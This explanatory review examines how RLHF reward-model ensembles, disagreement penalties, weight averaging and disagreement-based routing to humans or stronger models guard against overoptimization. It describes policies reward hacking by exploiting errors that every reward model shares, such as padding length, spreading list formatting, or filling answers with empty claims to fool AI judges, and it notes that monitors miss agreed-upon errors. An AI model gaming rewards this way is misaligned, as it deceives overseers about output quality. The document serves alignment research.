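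The researchers trained each model on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 pairs each and tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with known preferences. The Bayesian head ranked highest in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback.

The starting model made a large difference. Heads on a frozen language model did well if that model had already been trained on 26 million preference pairs to score responses. On a general language model, they did worse than LoRA adapters and dropout, which change the model's internal representation. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to greater overconfidence. Overconfidence weakens a disagreement penalty because the ensemble's members give similar scores even where they are wrong.

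Calibration looked good by the usual measure, with the gap between predicted and actual preference rates typically below 0.10. The error of the interval bounds was typically below 0.04, though it rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on a general model with 32 billion parameters. But this error counts only cases where the true rate lies outside the bounds, so very wide intervals would have zero error. A small error therefore doesn't guarantee that the spread is larger where the model is wrong. *RewardUQ* also uses a fixed set of response pairs and doesn't train a policy, so it doesn't show whether the estimates remain reliable on outputs that a policy produces late in training.

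Other results give less reason to trust the spread of an ensemble's scores. In their audit on math problems, Afrin and Shihab found no rule, including a disagreement penalty, that clearly selected better responses than the mean score did. They also cite Gleave and Irving (2022), who reported that choosing training data by how much language reward models disagreed worked no better than choosing it at random.

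*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) offers a weaker hint, from three policies trained against the average of three reward models. From the first policy to the third, the paper's measure of damage from reward hacking rose from 31 to 146, while average disagreement rose only from 1.80 to 2.09. Three policies is a small sample, and some of the measurements conflict with the paper's own explanation.

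The spread therefore carries some information about error, but how much depends on the starting model and the data. A developer would have to check how well the spread predicts error on labelled outputs from the policy in question before relying on a penalty.

### Drift towards errors that all members share

Disagreement may be a good warning at the start of training, but penalizing it changes which outputs the policy produces. The penalty works only if training does not lead the policy to outputs like B.

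Coste and colleagues found that quality held up when they combined pessimistic aggregation with a small KL penalty, which supports penalizing disagreement. Under the variance penalty, disagreement grew by only about 20% during training with noisy labels. That growth figure is weak evidence on its own, because training directly rewarded low disagreement, and a policy could achieve it by exploiting errors that the reward models share. The steady gold score is better evidence that this did not happen on a large scale.

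But the experiment's design made shared errors less likely than they would be in practice. Randomly flipped labels don't favor any particular kind of response, so the experiment mostly tests how well pessimism handles random labelling mistakes and limited data, not consistent bias in the raters.

Even so, the PPO runs without a KL penalty suggest that the policy found errors common to all five ensemble members. Policies trained on the lowest of the five scores still overoptimized to some degree. Differences between the members' offsets may have contributed, but otherwise using the lowest score fails only when every member overrates an output.

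Using more varied members does not necessarily prevent this. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a paper on training with AI judges instead of correct answers, trained a policy on the judgements of four language models from different families, one of which was the policy itself. Each judge gave a probability that the solution to a math problem was correct, and the reward was the average logarithm of these probabilities. Accuracy rose at first but fell with longer training, while the ensemble's reward kept rising.

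The average logarithm is already fairly pessimistic. If three judges give a solution a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.68, but the average logarithm corresponds to a probability of only 0.29. One firm rejection therefore removed much of the policy's reward. Accuracy still fell, which suggests that the policy found wrong solutions that none of the judges firmly rejected. However, the test had no explicit disagreement penalty, so a stricter rule might have done better.

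There is also a theoretical case for using the mean alone. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a reward model is close to the true reward on the starting policy's outputs, the gain from training against it carries over to the true reward. It then derives how fast the average of several reward models converges as their number grows. But if those models come from different training runs on the same data, the average converges to a score that still contains their shared errors.

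They can be reduced if the members differ in more than the random seed used for reward-model training. Afrin and Shihab, summarizing earlier experiments, note that ensembles work especially well when their members already differ before that training begins.

### Good outputs that are unusual

A penalty can also lower quality by steering the policy away from good but unusual outputs, a risk Zhai and colleagues warned about in their own penalty. Coste and colleagues acknowledge that the lowest-score rule can reduce performance because it is so conservative.

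In the 2023 experiments, this drawback did not outweigh the benefit. At every KL weight that Coste and colleagues tried, using the ensemble's lowest score or penalizing variance matched or beat the average result for single reward models. But a policy with 1.4 billion parameters may rarely write something so good that reward models score it too low, so the drawback could be greater for a stronger policy.

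A newer comparison did find a large loss from worst-case training. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained policies with several methods and recorded the highest score each reached on a held-out gold reward model:

| Training method | Peak gold score |
|---|---|
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 |
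| PPO | 1.20 |
| Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) | 1.27 |
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 |

GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response with other responses to the same prompt. As used here, GRPO and PPO don't account for errors in the reward model, but both did better than the worst-case method.

Regret is the gap between a policy's reward and the best reward any policy could have earned under the same scores. In a constructed example, a reward model scores two responses at 2 and 1, and an adversary may change the scores by a total of 2 points. To maximize its worst-case reward, the policy should choose each response half the time, because the adversary would otherwise lower the score of the more frequent one. The reward model's ranking then has no influence on the policy. To minimize its worst-case regret, the policy should choose the higher-scoring response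 75% of the time, because avoiding that response would cause high regret if the scores were right.

The adversary in this method can change any response's score within a fixed budget, whereas an ensemble penalty lowers reward most where members disagree. The result is therefore a warning about excessive pessimism in general and does not show that ensemble penalties are too pessimistic. However, a developer who lowers β or raises c until the scores hardly matter would run into the same problem.

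Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, make the penalty more selective. They argue that methods which keep all outputs close to the policy's usual ones also block better responses that are only slightly unusual. They train a small network to predict a reward model's internal representations of typical responses. The network is less accurate on atypical responses, and the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the reward. The penalty uses a single reward model and the predictor, with no ensemble.

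They tested it with best-of-n on math problems (GSM8K and MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard), using a 3-billion-parameter policy. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when selecting from 512 responses.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

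The penalty helped on all three sets, even though the predictor was trained only on GSM8K problems. On two of them, choosing the most typical response without using the reward model worked even better, so the typical answer was apparently right more often than the one the reward model scored highest. The gains therefore offer little evidence that the penalty does not lower the scores of good but unusual responses.

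The best penalty strength also depends on the task. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 71.2% without a penalty to 76.0% when the penalty had 40% of the weight and 81.0% at 80%, then fell slightly to 79.8% at 100%. On BigBench-Hard, giving the penalty all the weight was clearly better than the mixture the researchers used. The researchers could measure these effects because both datasets have exact answers. For open-ended requests, a developer would need human labels to find out whether a stronger penalty was removing errors or good responses.

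## Where diversity among reward models comes from, and the errors that remain shared

A disagreement penalty, however strong, can't lower the reward for an error that every member makes. Developers can make such errors rarer by choosing members that have less in common. The table lists ways to do this, roughly from the smallest difference between members to the largest.

| What differs between members | What they usually still have in common |
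|---|---|
| Random seed for fine-tuning | Pretrained model, preference data, architecture |
| Subset of the preference data | Pretrained model, architecture, habits of the raters |
| Random seed for pretraining | Pretraining corpus, preference data, architecture |
| Architecture | Preference data, often the pretraining corpus |
| Developer | Probably much of the public text in their training data |
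| Kind of evaluator, such as a reward model and an exact verifier | Little beyond the definition of the task |

Much of this order is inferred from the right-hand column, because experiments have directly compared only a few of these sources. On some tasks, using different subsets of the data may matter more than using different pretraining seeds, since members with different pretraining seeds still learn from the same labels. But reward models trained on separate preference data can still share errors. Bai and colleagues (2022) trained two reward models on separate parts of their preference data, then used one to train a policy and the other to check it. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that this check may have understated overoptimization, because both reward models were pretrained on the same data.

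### Five pretrainings, five fine-tunings

Later work on this question builds on a 2023 experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The five runs at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and determined which part of the shared corpus each model saw. The researchers then fine-tuned every model five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each size and task.

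Two of the three tasks used human preference pairs, one for summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) and one for helpful dialogue. The third task was writing news summaries consistent with the article. Its reward models learned from text pairs labeled by whether one text follows from the other.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. At the largest size, they picked the preferred Reddit summary 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The standard deviation was at most 1.2 points across all tasks and model sizes.

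Best-of-n selection made the differences between reward models clearer. Out of 64 summaries, two of the largest reward models gave the highest score to the same summary 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 26% of the time if they did not. The table shows how much better the chosen summary appeared than a random one, depending on which reward model scored it.

| Who scores the chosen summary | 220 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
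|---|---|---|
| The reward model that chose it | 1.39 | 2.21 |
| Others from the same pretraining run | 1.32 | 1.96 |
| Others from different pretraining runs | 1.11 | 1.68 |

When reward models from other pretraining runs scored the largest models' choices, they found only about three quarters of the gain that the largest models' own scores showed. Scoring with models from the same pretraining run would have revealed less than half of this excess at the largest size, and about a quarter at the smallest.

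The largest ensemble members agreed on the best summary less often than the smallest. Agreement fell from 59% to 43% for models with the same pretraining, and from 30% to 26% for models with different pretraining. The argument that very large networks converge on similar solutions therefore doesn't hold for these reward models, at least up to 3 billion parameters.

Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per post at intervals during reinforcement learning and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings became less similar as training went on, especially under a weak KL penalty. Throughout training, they were less similar for pairs from different pretraining runs than for pairs from the same run.

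### What the extra diversity bought

Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models. The members of a pretraining ensemble came from different pretraining runs, while those of a fine-tuning ensemble shared a pretraining run and differed only in their fine-tuning seed. A larger T5 reward model compared each best-of-n output with an ordinary output from the same policy. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the best-of-n output won when the ensembles averaged their members' scores, with n = 64 for summaries and n = 32 for dialogue.

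| Task and size of members | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| Reddit summaries, 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

On summaries at the largest model size, an ensemble of five reward models with different fine-tuning seeds had a win rate 2 points higher than a single model's. With different pretraining seeds, the gain was 4.7 points. On dialogue, the pretraining ensemble was only 1.1 points better than the fine-tuning ensemble. Penalizing disagreement between the models did not improve results at this size. For the pretraining ensemble on summaries, subtracting the standard deviation from the mean score gave a win rate of 89.5%, and using the lowest score gave 88.3%, both below the win rate from the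 mean alone.

The larger T5 model was trained on the same preference data as the members, so it may have shared some of their errors. As a second check, the researchers used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on these data, to compare outputs. Its comparisons also favored the pretraining ensemble on summaries. On dialogue they showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble, though both were better than single models.

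In reinforcement learning, varying the pretraining seed across reward models delayed overoptimization but did not prevent it. The next table shows how the larger T5 model scored the quality of dialogue policies trained against reward models with 220 million parameters.

| KL weight | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
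| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

At a KL weight of 0.025, the pretraining ensemble still produced a usable policy, although its quality had started to fall, while the other two had lost nearly all their gains. Results were much better with 3-billion-parameter reward models. On summaries at the lowest KL weight, the two kinds of ensemble then scored 2.37 and 2.36, compared with 1.73 for single models. Evaluation with PaLM 2 showed more overoptimization than evaluation with the T5 judge, which suggests that the figures in the table are somewhat too favorable. Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion than Coste and colleagues, whose preference labels came from a model instead of people.

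### Errors that no ensemble stopped

Eisenstein and colleagues also read the policies' outputs and looked for features that had changed drastically in training. They traced five such changes in policies trained on the mean score of a pretraining ensemble with 770 million parameters per member:

- In dialogue, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to roughly 50%. In the preference data it was about 8%, for preferred and rejected responses alike.
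- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest passage that a Reddit summary copied from the post also doubled.
- News summaries became much shorter.
- Far fewer of the news summaries contained numbers.

These changes probably have different causes. Raters had slightly preferred longer Reddit summaries and ones that copied more, so the members learned a weak pattern from the data, and the policy exaggerated it far beyond anything the raters had seen. Lists were equally common in preferred and rejected responses, so a simple rater preference for lists can't explain their spread. The members may have picked up something that tends to accompany lists.

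A news summary without numbers can't get a number wrong, so a high score for consistency with the article may be correct, but the score doesn't measure whether the summary is informative. All members of the ensemble were trained to score only consistency, and adding more members would not have changed that. This may be why ensembles helped little on this task and why the choice of seeds made hardly any difference. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that every model learned the same simple strategy of rewarding short responses.

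Some of these errors varied across ensemble members. When the researchers trained a separate policy on each of the five dialogue reward models, only three of the policies wrote about 50% of their responses as lists. Training on the ensemble gave a similar result to those three. Giving more weight to the lowest scores might have slowed the spread of lists, but the researchers analyzed only the mean score.

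Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the ensemble's failure to flag most of these changes to a known weakness of ensembles. Members disagree about borderline cases near the training data, but they can agree too much far from it because they all extrapolate in the same way. For example, suppose the summaries in the training data have about 40 words, and slightly longer ones are slightly better. Five members learn to add 0.020, 0.0225, 0.025, 0.0275 and 0.030 points per extra word. All five then raise the score of a 45-word summary by 0.10 to 0.15 points, and that of a padded 100-word summary by 1.2 to 1.8.

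Disagreement grows with distance in this example, reaching a standard deviation of 0.21 on the padded summary. But the mean has risen by 1.5, so subtracting the standard deviation still leaves a gain of 1.29. The example also shows how reward models can agree less and less on how to rank a policy's late outputs while all still overrating them.

Eisenstein and colleagues expect the same failure from other uncertainty estimates, including dropout, that ignore distance from the training data. They recommend methods that measure this distance directly. The penalty on atypical responses that Yu and colleagues tested in 2026 works this way.

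### Averaging weights instead of scores

Running five reward models on every output takes about five times as much compute as running one. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by fine-tuning several reward models from one pretrained language model, then averaging each weight across them instead of averaging their scores. The result is a single reward model the same size as each of the originals.

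Averaging the members' weights works only if the members are already similar in a particular sense, and computing the same function is not enough. Take a small network with two hidden units that computes max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which equals x for any input. Its hidden weights are 1 and −1, and so are its output weights. Swapping the two hidden units gives a second network that computes the same function, with weights −1 and 1 in both places. Averaging the two networks makes every weight zero, so the merged network returns 0 for every input.

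Members that start from the same pretrained model usually avoid this problem, because fine-tuning moves them only a short way and their hidden units keep their roles. Ramé and colleagues checked this for pairs of reward models. If φ₁ and φ₂ are the weights of two members and t is between 0 and 1, they found that

accuracy((1 − t)φ₁ + tφ₂) ≥ (1 − t) · accuracy(φ₁) + t · accuracy(φ₂).

This property, called linear mode connectivity, does not hold for networks trained from scratch, even if they start from the same random weights. Weight averaging therefore can't combine models with different pretraining seeds, the source of diversity that helped most in the T5 experiment. It also can't combine models with different architectures, whose weights don't correspond at all.

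Ramé and colleagues diversify their reward models by varying the data order, learning rate and dropout rate. Some models also start from different checkpoints, saved while the language model was learning to write summaries, before any reward-model training. They treat these as increasing degrees of diversity. They also tried averaging two checkpoints from one reward-model run, which needs less training but gave poorer results. Early checkpoints were less accurate, and late ones were too similar to each other.

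### What weight averaging does to shared error

When ensemble members have similar weights, averaging their weights gives nearly the same scores as averaging their predictions. Ramé and colleagues explain the remaining difference with a simplified network in which one layer detects features of a response and the next gives each feature a weight. They assume that each training run learns feature j with probability p_j. The feature's value in both layers is 1 if the run learns it and 0 otherwise.

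When a developer averages the scores of many such members, feature j has weight p_j, the fraction of runs that learn it. If the developer averages the members' weights instead, the feature's detector and the weight applied to its output both shrink to p_j, so the feature's overall weight is their product, p_j². A feature that one run in five learns then has weight 0.04 instead of 0.2. A feature that every run learns keeps its full weight of 1 either way.

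Weight averaging therefore suppresses individual error more than an ordinary ensemble does, but it does not reduce shared error. In a test with 25% of the training labels reversed, the merged model fitted the false labels less closely than an ensemble did and was more accurate on summaries from new policies. Each run had apparently memorized false labels in its own way. But weight averaging can also suppress a correct feature that few members learn. If one reward model in five had learned to respond to the coin in CoinRun and the other four to the wall, weight averaging would shrink the coin's influence to a fifth of what it has in an ordinary ensemble. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every member relies mainly on length, the merged model probably will too.

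In Ramé and colleagues' main result, a policy trained on six merged reward models won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained on the best single one. The judge was a large language model that had also labelled the training data, so any bias it had counted as quality. A separate, larger reward model with its own pretraining also gave the merged version higher scores, but by its scores quality still fell eventually. Merging ten models delayed the fall but did not raise the peak. Two merged models also did better than an ordinary ensemble of two, but this comparison is limited because Ramé and colleagues tested no larger ensembles.

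Merging also removes the disagreement signal, because the merged model returns only one score. Ramé and colleagues list this as a disadvantage, but they note that in the T5 experiments the plain mean often did about as well as rules that penalize disagreement. The loss is therefore small for a developer who only wants a better reward, but larger for one who wants a warning about individual outputs. That developer could keep the separate members and run them on a sample of outputs, using the full compute of an ensemble, though the spread of their scores would describe the members and not the merged model.

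### Merging experts inside one reward model

*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) creates diversity inside a single reward model. It makes eight copies, called experts, of some layers of a fine-tuned language model. One shared expert processes every token (a word or part of a word), and a small router picks two, four or six of the other seven for each token. The experts start out identical but become different during training because the router sends them different tokens.

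After training, Fu and Xue merge the experts in each layer into one. The shared expert gets 75% of the weight, and the other seven split the remaining 25%, about 3.6% each on average. A short calibration on 1,000 preference pairs adjusts the split among the seven.

This design provides even less of a disagreement signal than weight averaging. Each expert contributes to the output of one layer and never scores a response by itself, so there are no separate scores to compare even before the experts are merged. All the experts also come from the same language model and are trained on the same preference pairs.

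Fu and Xue trained policies using reward models with 1.1 billion parameters and measured quality with a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same preference data. With four or six active experts, the merged model generally led to higher quality than ensembles of four ordinary reward models with different seeds or a weight average of three. It was also four times as fast as the ensembles. Quality still declined after peaking but stayed well above the level for a single reward model.

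Other results make the advantage over ensembles look smaller. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, compared responses from the trained policies, the version with six active experts won 22.0% of comparisons with the four-model mean, lost 17.6% and tied the rest. The version with four active experts won 11.8% and lost 17.1%. Merging also may not be the cause of the benefit. With six active experts, the unmerged model's quality kept rising through most of training, while the merged model reached a higher peak and then declined.

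### Members from different developers

Ensembles that combine scores can include models whose weights could not be usefully averaged, but there is little evidence on how much including them reduces shared error. Abe and colleagues found that mixing architectures helped only slightly in image classifiers, and Kohli found correlated errors among judges from seven model families. Afrin and Shihab could not compare mixed panels of reward models with panels from one family, because both of their two-member panels consisted of DeBERTa models.

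In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, a policy learned to exploit four judges that differed in developer, architecture and pretraining. Three came from Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Hugging Face's SmolLM families, and Mistral developed the fourth with NVIDIA. Their combined reward was smoother than a single judge's, but accuracy still fell late in training, as it did with one judge.

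In the runs with one judge, solutions filled up with empty claims that the answer was the only logical conclusion, or kept repeating the final answer. The researchers attribute this to acquiescence bias, a tendency to answer yes. All four judges in the ensemble received the same question, whether the answer was correct, so they may have shared a weakness that came from the question rather than their training. Asking some judges to look for a mistake instead would have tested this.

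Giving the judge some correct answers worked better than adding more judges. When the researchers included the correct answer in the judge's prompt for 10% of the problems, accuracy remained stable through long training, and when they did so for 1%, it declined only slightly.

The logarithm in the reward may help to explain why so few answers were enough. Suppose a judge without the correct answer gives a wrong but persuasive solution a probability of 0.99 and a correct solution 0.95. The wrong solution's reward is about 0.04 higher. If the judge has the answer and gives the wrong solution 0.001 and the correct one 0.99, the wrong solution's reward is about 6.9 lower. If the judge has the answer for 1% of problems, this penalty averages about 0.07 across all problems, which is more than the 0.04 gain.

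The experiment used grade-school math problems, which have exact known answers. For open-ended requests, the check would be a human label. If the rater also favors long or confident answers, the loss on checked prompts would be smaller, so a larger share of prompts might need checking.

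## Disagreement as a reason to ask a human or a stronger model

In the math experiment with four AI judges, supplying correct answers for a small share of the problems helped more than adding judges. A developer who can check only a few cases has an obvious way to choose them, which is to pick those where ensemble members disagree. Checking a disputed output, unlike penalizing it, doesn't treat it as bad. The developer can send it to a human who labels it for the training data, to a reviewer who decides before anyone uses it, or to a stronger and slower model.

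### Asking for labels where a committee splits

The idea goes back to *Query by Committee* (1992), in which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky trained several models on the same examples and requested the next label for the example on which the models disagreed most. One of their two test problems was a guessing game in which each label reveals whether a chosen number is above or below a hidden threshold between 0 and 1.

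In a simple version of the game, the learner draws two thresholds at random from those still possible and checks whether they classify a candidate number differently. If they do, it asks for the number's label; otherwise it tries another number with two new thresholds. Each label requested this way removes 40% of the remaining range on average, so about 0.006 of the range is left after ten labels, compared with about 0.17 after ten numbers chosen at random, most of which fall where the answer is already known. In both problems, Seung and his co-authors found that error fell exponentially with the number of queries, but only as a power of the number of random examples.

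This gain depends on labels that are always right and a true rule that the committee can learn. Under those conditions, if members disagree about a number, at least one of them is wrong, and a single label settles the dispute. Human preference labels are less reliable for this purpose, since two raters may answer the same question differently.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied the idea to preference learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People compared pairs of short clips of simulated robots and Atari games. To choose these pairs, the researchers drew many candidates, used each reward model in an ensemble to predict which clip a person would prefer, and selected the pairs whose predictions had the highest variance.

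If three members give the first clip probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of being preferred, the variance is 0.107. If all three give 0.5, the variance is zero, so the rule skips the pair even though every member rates the two clips as equally likely to be preferred. Christiano and colleagues called the rule a crude approximation and reported that it made performance worse on some tasks. They wrote that queries would ideally be chosen by the expected value of the information they provide.

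### A negative result for language reward models

Gleave and Irving tested selection by disagreement on language models in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022). All members of their ensemble started from the same pretrained language model, but each had different starting values in its final layer and trained on its own random resample of the preference data. Choosing new comparisons by the ensemble's disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random.

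Further experiments suggested why. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but its disagreement was only weakly correlated with its errors. Both can be true at once. Suppose every member gives the first response a 60% chance of being preferred on each of 100 pairs, and raters prefer it on 60 of them. The predictions are perfectly calibrated and the members never disagree, but the ensemble picks the wrong response on 40 pairs.

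Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they came from a single pretrained model, and suggested pretraining several. Eisenstein and colleagues did this a year later and obtained members that differed more. But they used those ensembles to score outputs, so their results don't establish whether pretraining several models helps in choosing which comparisons to label.

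### Uncertain pairs against lopsided pairs

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) revisits the question with newer models. For each prompt, 30 open-weight language models from 12 families write a response. An ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model scores every response, and a selection rule uses the scores to pick two of them. A large language model then judges which is better, and the ensemble trains on the growing set of labels.

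Two of the selection rules use the ensemble's disagreement in different ways. Let g be the difference between the mean scores of two responses, and let w = β(s₁ + s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the members' scores and β is a constant. The optimistic estimate of the probability that the first response wins is σ(g + w), and the pessimistic one is σ(g − w). The first rule, InfoMax, picks the pair with the largest

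σ(g + w) − σ(g − w),

so it looks only for uncertainty about the winner. The second, DeltaUCB, picks the pair with the largest σ(g + w), which favors a big gap in quality as well as uncertainty.

Suppose one pair has g = 0 and w = 1, and another has g = 3 and w = 0.5. InfoMax scores the first pair 0.46 and the second 0.05, so it selects the near-tie for labeling. DeltaUCB scores them 0.73 and 0.97, so it selects the lopsided pair.

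The researchers trained a language model and a separate reward model on the data from each rule. The table shows the gain over the starting model, on a scale where 1 is a full score. The first column averages four benchmarks, and the second shows RewardBench 2, a test of reward models.

| How the rule picks two responses | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
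| Greatest uncertainty (InfoMax) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Greatest optimistic gap (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Random draws of the likely best and worst (DRTS) | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Best and worst after judging all 30 (MaxMin) | 0.111 | 0.318 |

Melikidze's group regard differences of at least 0.008 for the language model and 0.02 for the reward model as significant. By these thresholds, selecting by uncertainty alone produced a clearly worse language model than random selection. The reward model was 0.019 better, just short of significance.

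These results don't overturn Gleave and Irving's finding. The large gains came from rules that select for a gap in quality, and MaxMin achieved much of the gain without estimating uncertainty. Its drawback is that the judge has to score all 30 responses instead of two. The comparison includes no rule that uses the predicted gap alone, so it can't show how much the ensemble's disagreement contributes to DeltaUCB.

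Language models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DeltaUCB or DRTS still did better than those trained on 60,000 random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues explain that two answers far apart in quality give a cleaner training signal than two similarly good ones. Requesting labels for uncertain pairs often selects these close comparisons, where the label is most likely to be noise.

Their setting differs from Gleave and Irving's in two other ways. The labels came from an AI judge, whose errors may be more regular than those of human raters. Every prompt also received a label, so the experiment tested ways to choose which responses to compare, not which prompts a human should label.

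### Disagreement is not the value of an answer

Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, derive a rule closer to what Christiano and colleagues had wanted. An AI system rates a document on several aspects, a human can check only a few, and a statistical model combines all the ratings to predict a final score. If that model is linear, the value of asking a human about aspect j alone is

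β_j² · Var(h_j),

where h_j is the part of the human's rating that the AI ratings can't predict, and β_j is how strongly that part affects the final score.

The size of the disagreement between human and AI doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose an AI system always rates clarity 0.3 points higher than a human would. They disagree on every document, but anyone who knows about the bias can subtract 0.3, so asking the human adds nothing. Now suppose the system rates the evidence in every document at 0.6, while human ratings are 0.5 for half of the documents and 0.7 for the rest. The disagreement is only 0.1, but asking the human adds information because the system's ratings don't distinguish the two groups.

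Tan and her co-authors applied the rule to 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, dividing each review into ten aspects. With AI ratings alone, predictions of the average reviewer score were off by about 0.70 points on a 10-point scale. For one of the three language models, adding human ratings on three aspects reduced the error to 0.475, slightly below the 0.481 from all ten human ratings without AI. When the budget allowed human ratings on two aspects, choosing those with the largest predicted disagreement between AI and human gave errors 0.08 to 0.14 points higher than choosing them with the formula.

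The study used a language model to extract human ratings from existing reviews rather than recruiting reviewers. The scores to be predicted came from the same reviews, so the absolute errors are probably understated. With a budget of three, the formula chose the same aspects for every paper (the rigor of the claims, originality and significance), so a fixed list would have done just as well.

The formula never chose ethics, because only 1.6% to 3.8% of reviews discussed it and so its ratings hardly varied. The formula could miss a rare but serious safety problem for the same reason. Tan and colleagues recommend deciding in advance that humans will always check such aspects, whatever the formula's result.

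### A second model's surprise at an answer

For a system already in use, the immediate aim is to catch a wrong answer, not to collect training data. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measure how improbable the first model's answer is according to a second model. For a prompt x and an answer with tokens y₁, …, y_T, they define cross-model perplexity as

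CMP = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p_v(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})),

where p_v is the probability that the second model, the verifier, gives to each token after reading the prompt and the preceding tokens. If the verifier gives all three tokens of an answer a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.1. If it gives the last one only 0.01, the perplexity is 5.0. The verifier has to read the answer once but doesn't write anything, which keeps the cost low.

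A related signal, cross-model entropy, measures how widely the verifier spreads its probability over possible tokens at each position, regardless of which token the first model wrote. The table compares both signals with three alternatives. Each figure is the percentage of cases in which a wrong answer gets a higher warning value than a right one, so guessing would give 50%. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and TriviaQA consists of factual questions, given here without supporting text.

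| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier asked whether the answer is right | 51.8 | 52.6 | 60.3 |
| Cross-model entropy | 62.8 | 73.7 | 62.1 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 74.9 | 76.1 | 62.3 |
| Verifier writes its own answer for comparison | 75.6 | 78.9 | 89.8 |
| Spread of ten answers from the first model | 61.1 | 80.4 | 72.8 |

When asked for a verdict, the verifier did barely better than chance on two of the tests, although its token probabilities were informative. Perplexity did nearly as well as comparing two complete answers on MMLU, but far worse on the math problems of GSM8K. A wrong solution can consist mostly of plausible steps, and the verifier has to work out its own answer to find the mistake.

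Gorbett and Jana also used perplexity to decide which questions to pass to the stronger of two models. If the weak model has accuracy a_w, the strong one a_s, and the system reaches a(c) by passing on a share c of the questions, the recovered gain is

(a(c) − a_w) / (a_s − a_w),

averaged over all values of c. They state that random routing scores 0 on this measure, but by the formula it scores 0.5. If the two models are right on 42% and 72% of questions, passing on a random half gives 57%, which is half of the possible gain.

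By that standard, perplexity was useful on MMLU, with an average of 0.803, while the first model's own uncertainty, at 0.546, was only slightly better than random routing. On GSM8K, perplexity averaged 0.628 and the first model's uncertainty 0.583. A few pairs of models scored above 1, meaning the pair was more accurate than the strong model alone.

The verifier doesn't have to be much stronger. On MMLU, the difference in accuracy between the two models barely correlated with detection (0.12), and some of the best pairs were models of equal size from different families. But on TriviaQA with supporting text, the correlation was 0.63, probably because a model can't assign a low probability to a false fact unless it has learned the true one.

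Disagreement fails as a signal when both models lack the same knowledge. In one test on TriviaQA, Mistral wrote the answers and Qwen checked them, and their accuracies were only a percentage point apart. Qwen's perplexity ranked wrong answers above right ones only 42% of the time, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own uncertainty did so 85% of the time.

These tests used models with at most 8 billion parameters and questions with known answers, so they concern factual errors in small models, not unsafe behavior in large ones. Xu and colleagues routed uncertain pairs, which is closer to what a reward model does, but neither study tested using disagreement between several reward models to choose cases for a stronger judge.

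### Errors that never reach the reviewer

Routing by disagreement misses every error on which the members agree. McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Disagreement*, counted such errors in a system that sorts network traffic into four levels of severity. The system combines two simple classifiers, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and a nearest-neighbour method (which looks up the most similar past cases). Neither is a language model, so the experiment is very different from AI oversight, but it is unusually large, with 82,332 test records.

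The two classifiers were wrong on 19.3% and 19.7% of the records. Both were wrong on 13.4%, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors had been independent. When the classifiers disagreed, the system adopted the more severe verdict. Of the system's 17,000 errors, 57.2% occurred where the classifiers agreed.

The dangerous errors are those that rate an attack as less severe than it is. Of the 1,793 that remained, 1,625 (90.6%) occurred when the classifiers agreed, so disagreement could not catch them. That percentage is high partly because taking the more severe verdict had already corrected most of the dangerous errors that occurred when the classifiers disagreed. If the system had averaged the classifiers' probabilities instead, it would have made about 3,950 dangerous errors, and the same 1,625 would have been only about 41% of them.

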